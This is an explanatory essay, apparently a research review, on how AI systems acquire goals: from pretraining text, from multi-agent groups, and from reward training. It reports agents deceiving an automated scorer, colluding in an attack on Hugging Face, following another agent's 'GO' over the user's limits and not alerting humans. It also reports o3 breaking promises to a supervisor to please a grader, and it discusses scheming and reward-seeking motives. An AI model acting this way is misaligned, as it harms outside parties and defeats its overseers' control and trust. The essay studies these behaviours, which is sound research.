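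Marks and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4 the start of a sentence about being careful not to reveal its secret goal, and the model completed it with "making paperclips", the standard example of a dangerous goal in writing about AI. The model probably drew the answer from that writing, since post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded it. But the researchers had already written that there was a secret goal, so the answer gives no reason to think the model was pursuing one.

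### Changing the text

If models take their characters from text, different text should produce different assistants. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. They removed most discussion of AI from one model's training text. They added invented documents, about 1% of the total, to the text for two others, showing AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other. Each model then answered questions about what it would do as an AI assistant, such as whether to make its successor loyal to its developers' goals or to its own. The table gives the share of questions on which each model chose the harmful option.

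| Pretraining text | Questions with matching invented documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones, and adding them worked better than removing discussion of AI. The difference remained after post-training. With a prompt asking for good conduct, the model trained with good examples chose the harmful option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. However, the model trained on text about AI behaving badly also ended up behaving better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target, which would mean that models don't simply adopt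 the behaviour of the characters in their training text.

Each question offered two options, so the questions measured which one the model expected an AI assistant to choose. The models were too weak for tests of how they would act over a long task.

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) wrote a character into the text more directly, by inserting short comments into about 10% of the pretraining documents. In each comment, an invented assistant responded to the preceding text in the first person, guided by a written list of principles. They trained one model on the comments throughout pretraining and another on the same comments only near the end.

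The researchers then gave the models dilemmas that the comments had not addressed. In one, an AI discovers faked results in a trial of a life-saving drug and must decide whether to report them. The model that had seen the comments from the start chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the one that saw them late. The difference was only about 4 points for a smaller model with less training.

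Minder and colleagues also removed from post-training every example that cited certain principles. The model that had seen the comments from the start still cited those principles at 21% of its usual rate, while a model without the comments never did. The first model must therefore have drawn on something it learned in pretraining. But the improvement on the dilemmas also depended on post-training with conversations written in the same character's voice.

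Tice and colleagues found that timing mattered much less. After post-training, their model chose the harmful option 13.2% of the time when the good examples appeared throughout pretraining, and 15.2% when they appeared only in the last 1%. This is possibly because their documents showed AI systems facing choices much like those in the test, whereas Minder and colleagues' comments were about ordinary web pages. Their model therefore had further to generalise, which may take longer exposure.

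Minder and colleagues conclude that post-training can't install values that a model did not learn in pretraining. Their experiments don't support so strong a claim, because they used only one kind of post-training, in which the model imitates example conversations.

### Goals outside any character

The main objection to this view, which Marks and colleagues raise themselves, is that an assistant could have goals that belong to none of its characters. Programs have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level through reinforcement learning alone, starting from random weights and without human games to copy. Whatever goals those programs have, they didn't get them from characters in text. As reinforcement learning makes up more of a language model's training, there is more opportunity for goals to form in the same way.

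Such a goal could be hard to see. Suppose a developer rewards a model for keeping users talking. The model might learn to switch to whichever character a given user finds most engaging. The system as a whole would reliably keep users talking, but none of the characters would have that goal, so someone who examined them one by one would miss it.

*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the theory doesn't fully explain how AI systems behave now or will behave in future, and that relying on it to make a superintelligence safe is risky. A commenter replied that developers can shape a model's values in advance even though its training text contains no real examples of a well-behaved superintelligence. Tice and colleagues' experiment, in which invented examples changed a model's choices, gives that reply some support. But the reply doesn't answer the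 worry about reinforcement learning, which neither Tice and colleagues nor Minder and colleagues used. Marks and colleagues had the impression that the theory was no less useful in 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

They also tested whether preferences appear outside the Assistant's own speech. In their message, a user promises to flip a coin and give Claude Sonnet 4.5 a task it likes (a probability puzzle) if it lands heads, or one it dislikes (planning to poison a city's water) if it lands tails. The message breaks off just before the result, so the model has to continue the user's words. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the message, it favoured whichever result led to the task it preferred, while the pretrained model it was built from typically split close to evenly between heads and tails.

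Post-training therefore changed more than what the model writes as the Assistant. One explanation is that the model itself now has preferences that match the Assistant's. Another is that the model now gives the Assistant's traits to every character it plays, including the user. A third is that it has learned to tell stories that go the way the Assistant would like. All three explanations predict "heads", so the coin flip can't distinguish them. A consistent preference that the Assistant doesn't share would be more informative.

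## Can a group have goals its members were not given?

When agents learn from one another, a group can settle into behaviour that nobody taught any of its members. By the definition used so far, the group has a goal if it tends to bring about the same outcome across varied circumstances. Two especially informative ways to test this are to push the group away from the outcome and to replace some of its members.

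### Disturbance and replacement

Suppose three robots share the nine-cell floor, and each is programmed only to move towards the nearest robot when no other robot is in a neighbouring cell. The robots gather in a cluster, and if someone carries one of them to a far corner, the cluster forms again. The designer told each robot only to avoid being alone, so the group restores an outcome that no member was given. The robots' wheels also leave a pattern of tracks in the dust, but if someone sweeps it away, the robots do nothing to restore it.

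The cluster also stays intact when one robot is swapped for another with the same rule. This is weak evidence that the group has a goal its members were not given, because the new robot already had the rule. Replacing members is a good test only if the new members did not tend towards the outcome before they joined.

Lee and McShea (2020) turn the disturbance test into two measurements in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*. *Persistence* is how much more likely than chance something is to move towards a goal after a disturbance. *Plasticity* is how well it finds the goal from different distances, compared with a traveller that heads straight there. Both come in degrees, and something can have more of one than the other. A ball in a bowl has both, since it always rolls back to the bottom, but few people would say it has a goal. The philosopher Ernest Nagel excluded the ball because it has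 no parts that respond to one another. The three robots do respond to one another, so they meet Nagel's requirement. They don't need foresight to do so because, as *A Matter of Time* (2026) points out, a system can recover from a disturbance without anticipating anything.

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, ask whether treating a group as one rational agent correctly predicts what it does. One of their examples is a common learning system with two parts. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and its only objective is accuracy. The actor picks whichever action the critic rates highest. If going left starts to bring more reward than going right, the critic's predictions change and the actor goes left. The pair pursues reward, as its designer intended, although neither part has reward as its objective. Anything counts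 as rational if its supposed goal makes every outcome equally good, so Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two situations.

### Goals at several scales

In *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”*, the biologist Michael Levin (2019) argues that cells, organs, bodies and swarms can all have goals of their own, even when one is part of another. He defines an individual by the goals it can pursue. Its *cognitive light cone* is the region of space and time containing the events it can measure and try to affect. A tick's cone is tiny, while a dog's includes much of the past but, Levin suggests, not next month or the neighbouring town. A person's can stretch over decades and across the planet.

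Part of his evidence that groups of cells have larger goals than single cells comes from experiments that disturb the groups. When researchers put a tadpole's eyes and jaws in the wrong places, the organs moved along unusual paths and stopped once they had formed a largely normal frog's face. An organ can also last for decades while its cells die and are replaced. But the new cells carry the same genes as the old ones, much as the new robot carried the same rule.

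Another experiment that Levin describes suggests that genes aren't the whole explanation. Researchers changed the voltage of certain cells in genetically normal tadpoles, and pigment cells became invasive, as in cancer. Levin interprets this to mean that a cell cut off from its neighbours' signals goes back to looking after itself, so its light cone shrinks from the body to the cell. The result shows that signals between cells matter, but it is weaker evidence for a shrinking self, because the change in voltage might have made the cells spread in some more direct way.

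Many researchers think that this approach attributes minds too freely. Levin writes, in Noema's *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, that he has claimed cognition goes down to the molecular level. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims (2025), in *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary*, discuss several objections, one of which is that "learning" in a creature without neurons may only superficially resemble what psychologists study. Another is that describing a bacterium and an animal with the same feedback equations does not show that the two are related in any way that matters. A third is that cognition requires a kind of mental representation that bacteria lack. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims reply that biologists made great progress in understanding how development evolved without first agreeing on what "development" meant, but they warn that finding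 shared mechanisms is only a first step.

These objections mostly concern cognition, which a goal in the sense used here doesn't require. The ball in the bowl is a harder case, because Levin says a goal-directed system can be modelled as one that settles into certain states, and so can the ball. His best defence is that we should use a description only if it improves prediction and control. We can already predict everything the ball does from gravity, so describing it as having a goal adds nothing. But if we know the goal is to make a frog's face, we can predict where displaced organs will stop without knowing what route they will take.

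### Agreeing on a name

Rajcic and Søgaard have doubts about measuring goal-directedness, but they recommend simulating groups of agents to find out when goal-directed behaviour emerges. One of the simplest simulations is the naming game, a standard model of how conventions form. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) ran it with populations of language-model agents, typically 24 at a time. Agents met in random pairs and each picked a name from a fixed list, gaining points if the names matched and losing points if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last few meetings, and its instructions did not mention a wider population. The populations still came to agree on a single name.

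The researchers had specified that each agent should match its partner, but not that the whole population should agree or which name it should agree on.

Some populations favoured the same name from one run to the next, even though an agent with no memories showed no preference. Ashery and colleagues call this *collective bias*. To see how it could arise, suppose an agent with an empty memory picks A or B equally often, but an agent that remembers one success with each picks A 55% of the time. Testing the agents before they interacted would not reveal this preference. In the population, each extra choice of A gives another agent a reason to choose A next time, so the small preference grows.

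The researchers added agents that always used a rival name. The convention survived when there were few of these agents, but a large enough group could make everyone else switch. In similar experiments with people, the tipping point was about 25% of the group, or six members out of 24. Estimates from outside the laboratory range from 0.3% for some changes in language to 40% for conventions about gender in company leadership. Among the language models, the tipping point varied with the model and the convention.

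An established name therefore has persistence, at least against small disturbances, but it has little plasticity if a fresh start could just as easily lead to another name. A population with a collective bias is closer to having a goal, because it tends towards one particular name from a neutral start. Still, each agent only has to guess its next partner's choice and doesn't need to track the population, so the convention is more like the robots' cluster than a plan.

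### Passing on cooperation and enforcing rules

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had twelve agents running the same model play a donor game, in which one player gives up some resources and another receives twice as much. After each generation, the richest six stayed and six newcomers replaced the others. The newcomers read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Over ten generations, donations rose markedly among agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet but not among those running GPT-4o.

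Cooperation among the Claude agents outlasted many of the agents that had practised it, and newcomers could learn it from the survivors' strategies. The researchers doubled donations, kept the richest agents and gave newcomers access to old strategies, but they did this for both models, so the models' own tendencies must also have mattered. A harder test would be to add a few players that never donate, then remove them and see whether donations recover.

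*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster et al., 2022) describes an experiment in which a group could counteract disturbances by punishing its members. Agents trained by reinforcement learning gathered berries, including a poisonous kind whose harm was delayed. Eating a forbidden berry gave an agent a mark that the others could see. Agents were rewarded for punishing marked agents and penalized for punishing unmarked ones. In some groups, only the poisonous kind was forbidden, while others also had a "silly rule" against eating a harmless kind.

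Groups with the silly rule learned to enforce and obey the useful one sooner. The extra rule produced more violations, so agents had more practice at recognising and punishing them. Punishment is the kind of corrective response that the disturbance test is meant to detect. But the researchers wrote both rules and rewarded the agents for enforcing them, so the experiment shows how a group can come to uphold a norm but doesn't show how it could invent one.

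In larger, less orderly populations, it is easy to mistake activity for coordination. *Superminds Test* (2026) therefore recommends judging societies of agents by structured tasks that separate different levels of group ability, rather than by how much social activity they display. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (2026) compares how a group performs before, during and after a disruption. Users of this method must first choose which aspects of the group's well-being to measure, so a good score shows recovery in those aspects but would not show whether the group was trying to restore something else.

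### Twelve hundred agents and a message board

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation that became an unplanned experiment on a large group. It gave tens of thousands of agents separate exercises and meant to keep the agents isolated. Some exercises may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and these made up 93% of the exercises that agents later discussed with one another.

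One agent with an impossible exercise discovered that it could leave messages in a software store that all the agents used, and it asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The three researchers, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident.

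The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the exercises, but they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject answers obtained that way. They therefore spent much of their effort trying to find out how the scorer worked, deceive it, or hide that they had already seen an answer. The scorer did not check how they got their answers, so they could simply have submitted them.

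The investigators had AI agents label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the exercise, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
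| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program used in the exercise | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

Several agents volunteered for experiments that might teach the others something but would almost certainly ruin their own attempts if the experiments failed. One wrote that the results would arrive only after its run had ended, but that it would go ahead because doing so was altruistic. Others had to be persuaded. One agreed after another agent told it that its attempt was already worthless and that the information would save hundreds.

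Not all of this help was purely unselfish. Many volunteers thought they had already spoiled their chances by seeing an answer, so they had little to lose. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment cancelled its own version when it judged the risk to its score too high. OpenAI had also trained its models to work together when given a tool for doing so, and some agents may have treated requests on the board as instructions.

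A few agents refused. One read about the attack and wrote, "clearly unethical. We won't." Another asked the group for permission to email the owner of a private dataset and dropped the idea after a veto on ethical grounds. Some took part but avoided particular actions, such as deleting Hugging Face's systems. Ethical concerns rarely changed what agents did, however. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack took part in the attack. The investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried.

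A reluctant agent could also defer to another agent. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because the user had not authorised an attack on an outside company. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first one carried on.

### Did the group restore its aims?

The best evidence for a group goal is that some projects outlasted the agents working on them. The agent that founded the board passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same exercise and a larger budget. The newcomer then organised hundreds of other agents, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. When one approach to the scorer failed, agents tried others.

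The board's conventions also persisted as agents were replaced. On 9 July an agent set up a personal mailbox, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent did the same, apparently independently, and this time others copied it. Agents also began signing messages cryptographically after some cases of mistaken identity, and a later wave of agents adopted the practice when they found the board. Agents followed other conventions less consistently. They could ask others to hold off on an action, but some ignored these requests, and one coordinator allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan.

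Agents probably brought a tendency to create message boards with them, as the replacement robot did, and this would explain why the board also appeared to pass the disturbance test. Agents had been using the software store to communicate since May. OpenAI erased their messages when it rebuilt the store in early July, and by 8 July agents had created a new board by a different method. Its founder did not know that agents had started another board a few hours earlier the same day, which suggests that individual agents were prone to create them. OpenAI's technical report adds that agents from the main model had trained during the months when the earlier board existed, and that training had reinforced improvised communication.

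The attack on Hugging Face did not recover from its largest disturbance, early on 12 July, when many agents stopped running at once, including its main coordinators, and activity fell sharply. Losing so many members might have stopped any group, but the attack had also failed to produce useful information about the scorer. One leading organiser had already lost interest when the agents it had assigned found no link between Hugging Face and the exercises. An agent drops an instrumental goal when it no longer seems to serve a further aim, so the attack looks like a means that the group dropped while it continued to pursue the aim of getting past the scorer.

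Yet most of the agents had their own reasons to get past the scorer. Each was stuck on an exercise and could benefit from a general way to cheat, just as people in a queue can all want the same door to open. The experiments that disadvantaged the agents running them are better evidence of a group goal, because they make most sense as contributions to the group's later knowledge. But even these could be explained by each agent having a general disposition to help its peers, with only the results existing at the group level.

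The written reasoning can't settle this, since an agent may act for reasons it doesn't write down. Wijk and colleagues also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and about 5% of the agents involved were running that model. They found that it made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. The participation figures don't show how most agents would behave, because the transcripts came only from agents that had encountered the board or the attack. The setting was also unusual. In later tests, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could drop more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT.

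OpenAI believes that the agents generalised this behaviour from training in which collaboration was useful. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, caution that observations of the incident do not establish how the agents acquired it. Researchers could test this by training two versions of a model, one with other agents and one alone, then giving both the same impossible exercises and an empty board. If only the version trained with other agents used the board, the tendency would come mainly from training. If both used it, the exercises and the board would explain more. Adding agents trained alone to a board already in use would then show how much of its purpose they picked up from the group.

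## What goals does reward training leave behind?

OpenAI's agents seem to have brought their habit of improvising message boards from training, although presumably no reward function included anything about message boards. In reinforcement learning, a trained agent's goal often differs from what the reward function rewards, even though somebody writes that function in full. The function affects the agent only through the situations that come up in training, and many different goals can earn the same reward there.

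### Many goals earn the same reward

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a famous example that Langosco and colleagues reported in 2022. Their agent played CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs through a level full of obstacles. The agent was rewarded for collecting a coin, but it learned to run to the right.

In training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" required the same moves. The reward function distinguished between them, since an agent that runs past a coin earns nothing, but this never happened in training and so couldn't affect what the agent learned. A million more levels of the same kind would not have changed this. A few levels with the coin somewhere else would have distinguished these two goals, but not others, such as "get the coin" and "get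 anything round and yellow".

CoinRun and the cheese maze show that an agent can learn the wrong goal when several are tied, but not how to predict which one it will learn. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) looked for a pattern by training many agents on slightly different goals.

### Preferences that nobody trained

Each of Brown and Young's agents saw a picture of a small maze containing an object, such as a red cross. It received +1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for every other step. The objects came in three colours and four shapes, and the researchers trained one agent on each of the 12 combinations for 3 million steps. They then trained copies of these agents on a red or black object for another 3 million steps, producing 96 more agents.

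Next, they put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They added a new colour and two new shapes, making 276 possible pairs, and tested every agent in 100 mazes for each pair.

Nothing in the training reward determines whether an agent that has learned to find red crosses should prefer a green ring or a black diamond. It could have wandered about, or preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that

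$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{score}(A) - \text{score}(B))}}.$$

If two objects have equal scores, the agent has a 50% probability of choosing either one. If one object's score is higher by 1, the probability of choosing it is about 73%. No set of scores can reproduce circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The researchers fitted the scores to three-quarters of the data, and these scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs.

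The agents therefore had fairly consistent emergent preferences about objects they had never encountered. They usually cared more about an object's shape than its colour, and crosses affected their preferences most. Earlier research had found that image-processing networks of this type tend to rely on shape, so the choice of network helped influence which of the tied goals the agent learned.

Early goals also persisted. An agent trained first on a black object and then on a red one still tended to value black after black stopped earning reward. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the second goal's new features. In those cases, swapping the two stages could change the agent's final preferences considerably.

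### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young's agents each had 4.8 million adjustable parameters. To predict their preferences, the researchers invented a method called *latent policy gradients*, which replaces the network with ten numbers, one for each colour and shape, and simulates how training would change them. A simplified version works like this:

1. Start with a value of 0 for every colour and shape.
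2. Work out an object's value $v$ by adding the values of its colour and its shape. The agent reaches the object, instead of running out of time, with probability $e^v/(1+e^v)$.
3. For the first training goal, raise the values of its colour and shape equally until the object's value reaches a ceiling.
4. Keep all the values and do the same for the next goal.

Suppose the ceiling is 4, at which the agent reaches its goal about 98% of the time. Training on a black diamond raises "black" to 2 and "diamond" to 2. A red diamond then already has a value of 2 because of its shape, which is 2 short of the ceiling, so training on it raises "red" and "diamond" by only 1 each.

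| Training history | Diamond | Red | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Black diamond, then red diamond | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Red diamond, then black diamond | 3 | 2 | 1 |

This small calculation reproduces the patterns from the mazes. Black keeps its value through the second stage because nothing in that stage lowers it. The shared shape gains value, and the agent learns less about red than it would have from red diamonds alone. The last two agents trained on the same two goals and would both score almost perfectly on either, but one prefers a black ring to a red one and the other prefers the red ring.

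The full method allows some features to gain value faster than others, and training on one feature to affect the value of another. If shape gained four times as much value as colour, an agent trained on a red cross would value crosses at 3.2 and red at 0.8, so it would choose a black cross over a red ring. Brown and Young estimated these speeds and spillovers from the data, using 57 settings for all 298 agents in the full study. Of those agents, 190 had trained in other ways, many with a distracting second object in the maze.

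The method predicted preferences better than the alternatives tested. Settings estimated only from agents with one stage of training also worked for agents with two. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full one, so order accounts for a fairly small share of the differences between agents and mattered less than what they had trained on.

Brown and Young used one kind of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, and their objects could be broken down neatly into colour and shape. Nobody knows whether a language model's goals break down in a similar way. Still, the experiment shows that the goals that remain after training can be predictable even when the reward function doesn't specify them.

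### Does an agent learn to want reward?

The possible goals discussed so far have been things in the world, such as coins and crosses. The goal could also be reward itself. An agent that sought reward, and understood how its trainers awarded it, would get the coin wherever they put it.

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reward training need not produce such an agent. A robot on the nine-cell floor might have a policy that receives a camera image and returns a move. After each run, the training algorithm uses the reward to adjust the policy, but the policy never receives the reward as an input. It can therefore become very good at earning reward without containing anything that represents reward.

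In Turner's account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) repeats his example of a litter-collecting robot. Training might give the robot a rule such as "if there is litter near the centre of view, grab it". This rule is active only in certain circumstances and isn't about reward. Shard theory, which Turner helped to develop, holds that an agent's values are a collection of such context-dependent influences, called shards.

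Others predict that powerful AI systems will pursue reward for its own sake, or some almost arbitrary long-term goal. Mallen and Shlegeris argue that these predictions share a basis. Training strengthens patterns inside an AI system according to the behaviour they produce, so we should expect to find patterns whose behaviour causes them to be kept.

Their main example is a coding agent rewarded for the number of tests its code passes, plus a score from another model that judges its work. To predict whether training will keep a given motive, they ask whether an agent with that motive would act in ways that earn reward. Suppose an agent wants a high number in the log file that records its rewards. Training favours this motive while passing tests is the easiest way to raise that number. If the agent learns to edit the log without affecting the reward used in training, training no longer favours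 the motive. Whether training keeps a motive can therefore depend on the agent's abilities.

Mallen and Shlegeris derive three types of motive that could earn the maximum reward.

| Type | What the agent seeks | Why it would earn full reward | Expected behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | Reward, or continued influence over what the AI system does | Reward determines which motives keep their influence | Probably keeps doing whatever is still rewarded or selected |
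| Schemer | Something that its continued use would help bring about, such as more paperclips in the long run | It must earn reward to remain in use | Tries to gain long-term power |
| Optimal kludge | Several narrower things, each in its own setting | Together they lead to the same actions as seeking reward | Depends on the mixture |

Shard theory's prediction belongs in the last row. All three types can behave identically in training, so we can't use the principle of selection to predict which one training will produce.

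Reward training may not leave behind the motive that the developer intended. For example, if an agent is rewarded for passing tests and some of the tests are wrong, an agent that tries to write correct code will score lower than one that also satisfies the faulty tests. Each such error in the reward makes the intended motive less likely to survive training. Mallen and Shlegeris don't conclude that it will disappear, because training rarely continues until behaviour is optimal.

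Readers of Mallen and Shlegeris's essay on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, said it left out two ways that goals might change after they form. A capable system might reflect on its motives and change them. Some systems may also keep learning while in use, whereas the essay's model treats training and use as separate.

### What selection starts with

When several motives would earn the same reward, the outcome depends partly on what was there before. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to Bayesian reasoning, in which a conclusion depends on both the evidence and the prior probability. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of a language model, turns a similar idea into a forecast, using an equation from population genetics. In its simplest form, the equation is

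$$\frac{dL}{dt} = k\,g, \qquad L = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Here $p$ is how often the model shows a behaviour, $g$ is how much more reward that behaviour earns than the alternatives (in standard deviations), and $k$ is a constant that depends on the training method. $L$ is the log-odds of the behaviour, which is 0 when $p$ is 50%.

Suppose two behaviours have the same constant advantage, which adds 1 to $L$ every 100 steps. At the start, one occurs 1% of the time, where $L$ is −4.6, and the other 0.01% of the time, where $L$ is −9.2. Considered separately, the first would reach 50% after about 460 steps and the second after about 920. If training stops at step 600, the first will be at about 80% and the second below 4%. A behaviour that never occurs can't become more common this way, however much reward it would earn.

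The Beam researchers estimated the constant from a single training run. They could then predict whether a given misbehaviour would become more or less common under different reward functions, using only measurements taken before reinforcement learning began. Across 318 runs, their related equation for the reward itself was also better than a simpler method at predicting how much each part of the reward would rise. This is good evidence that researchers can forecast behaviours they can count. Motives are harder to forecast, because the same behaviour can come from several different motives.

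*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* concludes that exploration determines which motives the reward function evaluates. A language model begins training with the characters it has learned from text, and Mallen and Shlegeris think this is why many current models never try some kinds of cheating that would have been rewarded, and so finish training without them. Developers can rely on this less as they use more reinforcement learning.

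There are far more possible long-term goals than kinds of reward-seeking, and almost any of them could lead to scheming, so schemers are more likely if training picks among motives more or less at random. But a schemer has to work out each time that earning reward will serve its real goal, which takes more reasoning than seeking reward directly. A collection of narrow habits needs even less reasoning, so it may be faster. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* also points out that training never exercises the part of a schemer that would stop it seeking reward when doing so no longer helped. That part might disappear, leaving an agent that simply seeks reward. None of these arguments includes a measurement of how large the effect is, so it is hard to say how they add up.

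### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

The main argument against the view that reward training leaves behind a collection of narrow habits is that such habits don't help in an unfamiliar environment. A coding agent that has only learned how to pass one set of tests must learn new habits for the next set, while an agent that has learned to work out what will be rewarded can use the same method again. Training in each new environment then strengthens this general method a little.

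*Physics of RL*, an essay that presents a deliberately simple mathematical model, works out when this should happen. It sorts an AI system's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. Three quantities matter:

- the *skill gap*, or how much better the attempts that involve reasoning about reward do at the start
- *learnability*, or how fast each kind of attempt improves with practice
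- *transfer*, or how far a change in one environment carries over to others.

In a single environment, reasoning about reward becomes more common as long as it works better than the habits specific to that environment. Those local habits are also improving, and once they work equally well, reward-seeking stops gaining. If reward-seeking starts at 0.01% and its log-odds rise by 3 before that happens, it reaches only 0.2%. If there are four such environments, and the gains in reward-seeking transfer completely while the local habits don't transfer at all, the log-odds rise by 12 and reward-seeking reaches 94%.

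Real transfer would be incomplete, but the essay's simulations give the same general result under looser assumptions. If reward-seeking has an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as local skills, even a very rare tendency to seek reward can become dominant when training is varied enough.

Readers questioned the conditions this result depends on. Reasoning about reward takes effort, which the model doesn't account for. Local habits may also make the best strategies easier to find. Another reader observed that arithmetic probably generalises well across environments too, though it is not reward-seeking. Varied training should favour general strategies, but honestly trying to understand and carry out each task is also a general strategy. Reward-seeking does better only where the reward doesn't match the task.

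Most arguments about why traits spread in training are still qualitative. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. The researchers tested it on several training set-ups and models, and hope such measurements will give people a common way to compare and test the qualitative arguments.

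Reward-seeking also makes goal misgeneralisation harder to prevent. Varying the training levels, the obvious remedy for the CoinRun agent, rules out goals like "go right", but it can't rule out reward-seeking, because a competent reward-seeker earns full reward at every level.

### Measuring reward-seeking

A reward-seeker and an agent with the intended goal behave alike whenever the reward matches that goal. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about its grader, the automated process that scores its work. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

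The researchers wrote thousands of false documents, such as blog posts and meeting transcripts, and trained two copies of a model on them. One copy learned that the grader prefers double quotation marks in computer code and that users prefer single ones. The other learned the reverse. If the model follows the grader, the first copy should use double quotation marks and the second should use single ones. The documents had to give the grader and users conflicting preferences because, in early trials that described only one party's wishes, models often attributed the same wishes to the others.

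If $R_1$ is how often the first copy uses double quotation marks and $R_2$ is how often the second does, the measure is

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}.$$

A positive number means the model sides with the grader. To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open-weight model, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, but on three of four sets of tasks it scored the user-pleasing version as leaning slightly towards the grader. The original model already leaned that way, and the training to please users was the least effective of the three.

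They then applied the method to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later snapshots sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. This increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain on the other two. The models' choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so the models were not just becoming more responsive to authority in general.

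The researchers also tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but then needed the tool to finish its task.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

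According to the documents in both cases, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late snapshot was the more honest of the two when it believed honesty would be rewarded, so testing its honesty under that belief would have given a misleadingly good result. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

A later snapshot might also be better at absorbing the documents, or reason for longer and so be more likely to recall them. Højmark and colleagues concluded that none of these explanations adequately accounts for the change. They also cite Anthropic research on another model, Claude Fable 5, which found that the model represents its grader internally and that suppressing this representation changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This suggests that representing the grader helped at least that model earn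 reward.

Reward-seeking doesn't always appear. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This is evidence against the idea that any substantial amount of reinforcement learning produces a reward-seeker, but it doesn't overturn the finding about o3, because the two models and their training differ in many ways.

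Turner was therefore right that a model need not seek reward, but some models have come to seek it. The result for o3 also doesn't contradict shard theory as a whole. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model may do in some situations but not others. A model that thinks about graders when it writes code, and about the user when it chats, would have reward-seeking as one of its context-dependent drives. Mallen and Shlegeris mention a model trained by Anthropic researchers that cared about cheating for reward in coding tasks but behaved well in conversation.

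The measurements also can't show whether o3 sought the grader's approval as a final goal or as a means to something else, since either would make its behaviour follow its beliefs about the grader. Mallen and Shlegeris describe a test that could help. Developers would credibly offer an AI system a high reward for doing something harmful, and the system would know that if it accepted, they would train the tendency out of it. A system that wanted reward for its own sake would accept. One that wanted to keep its influence would have a reason to refuse, but so would one that didn't want to do harm.

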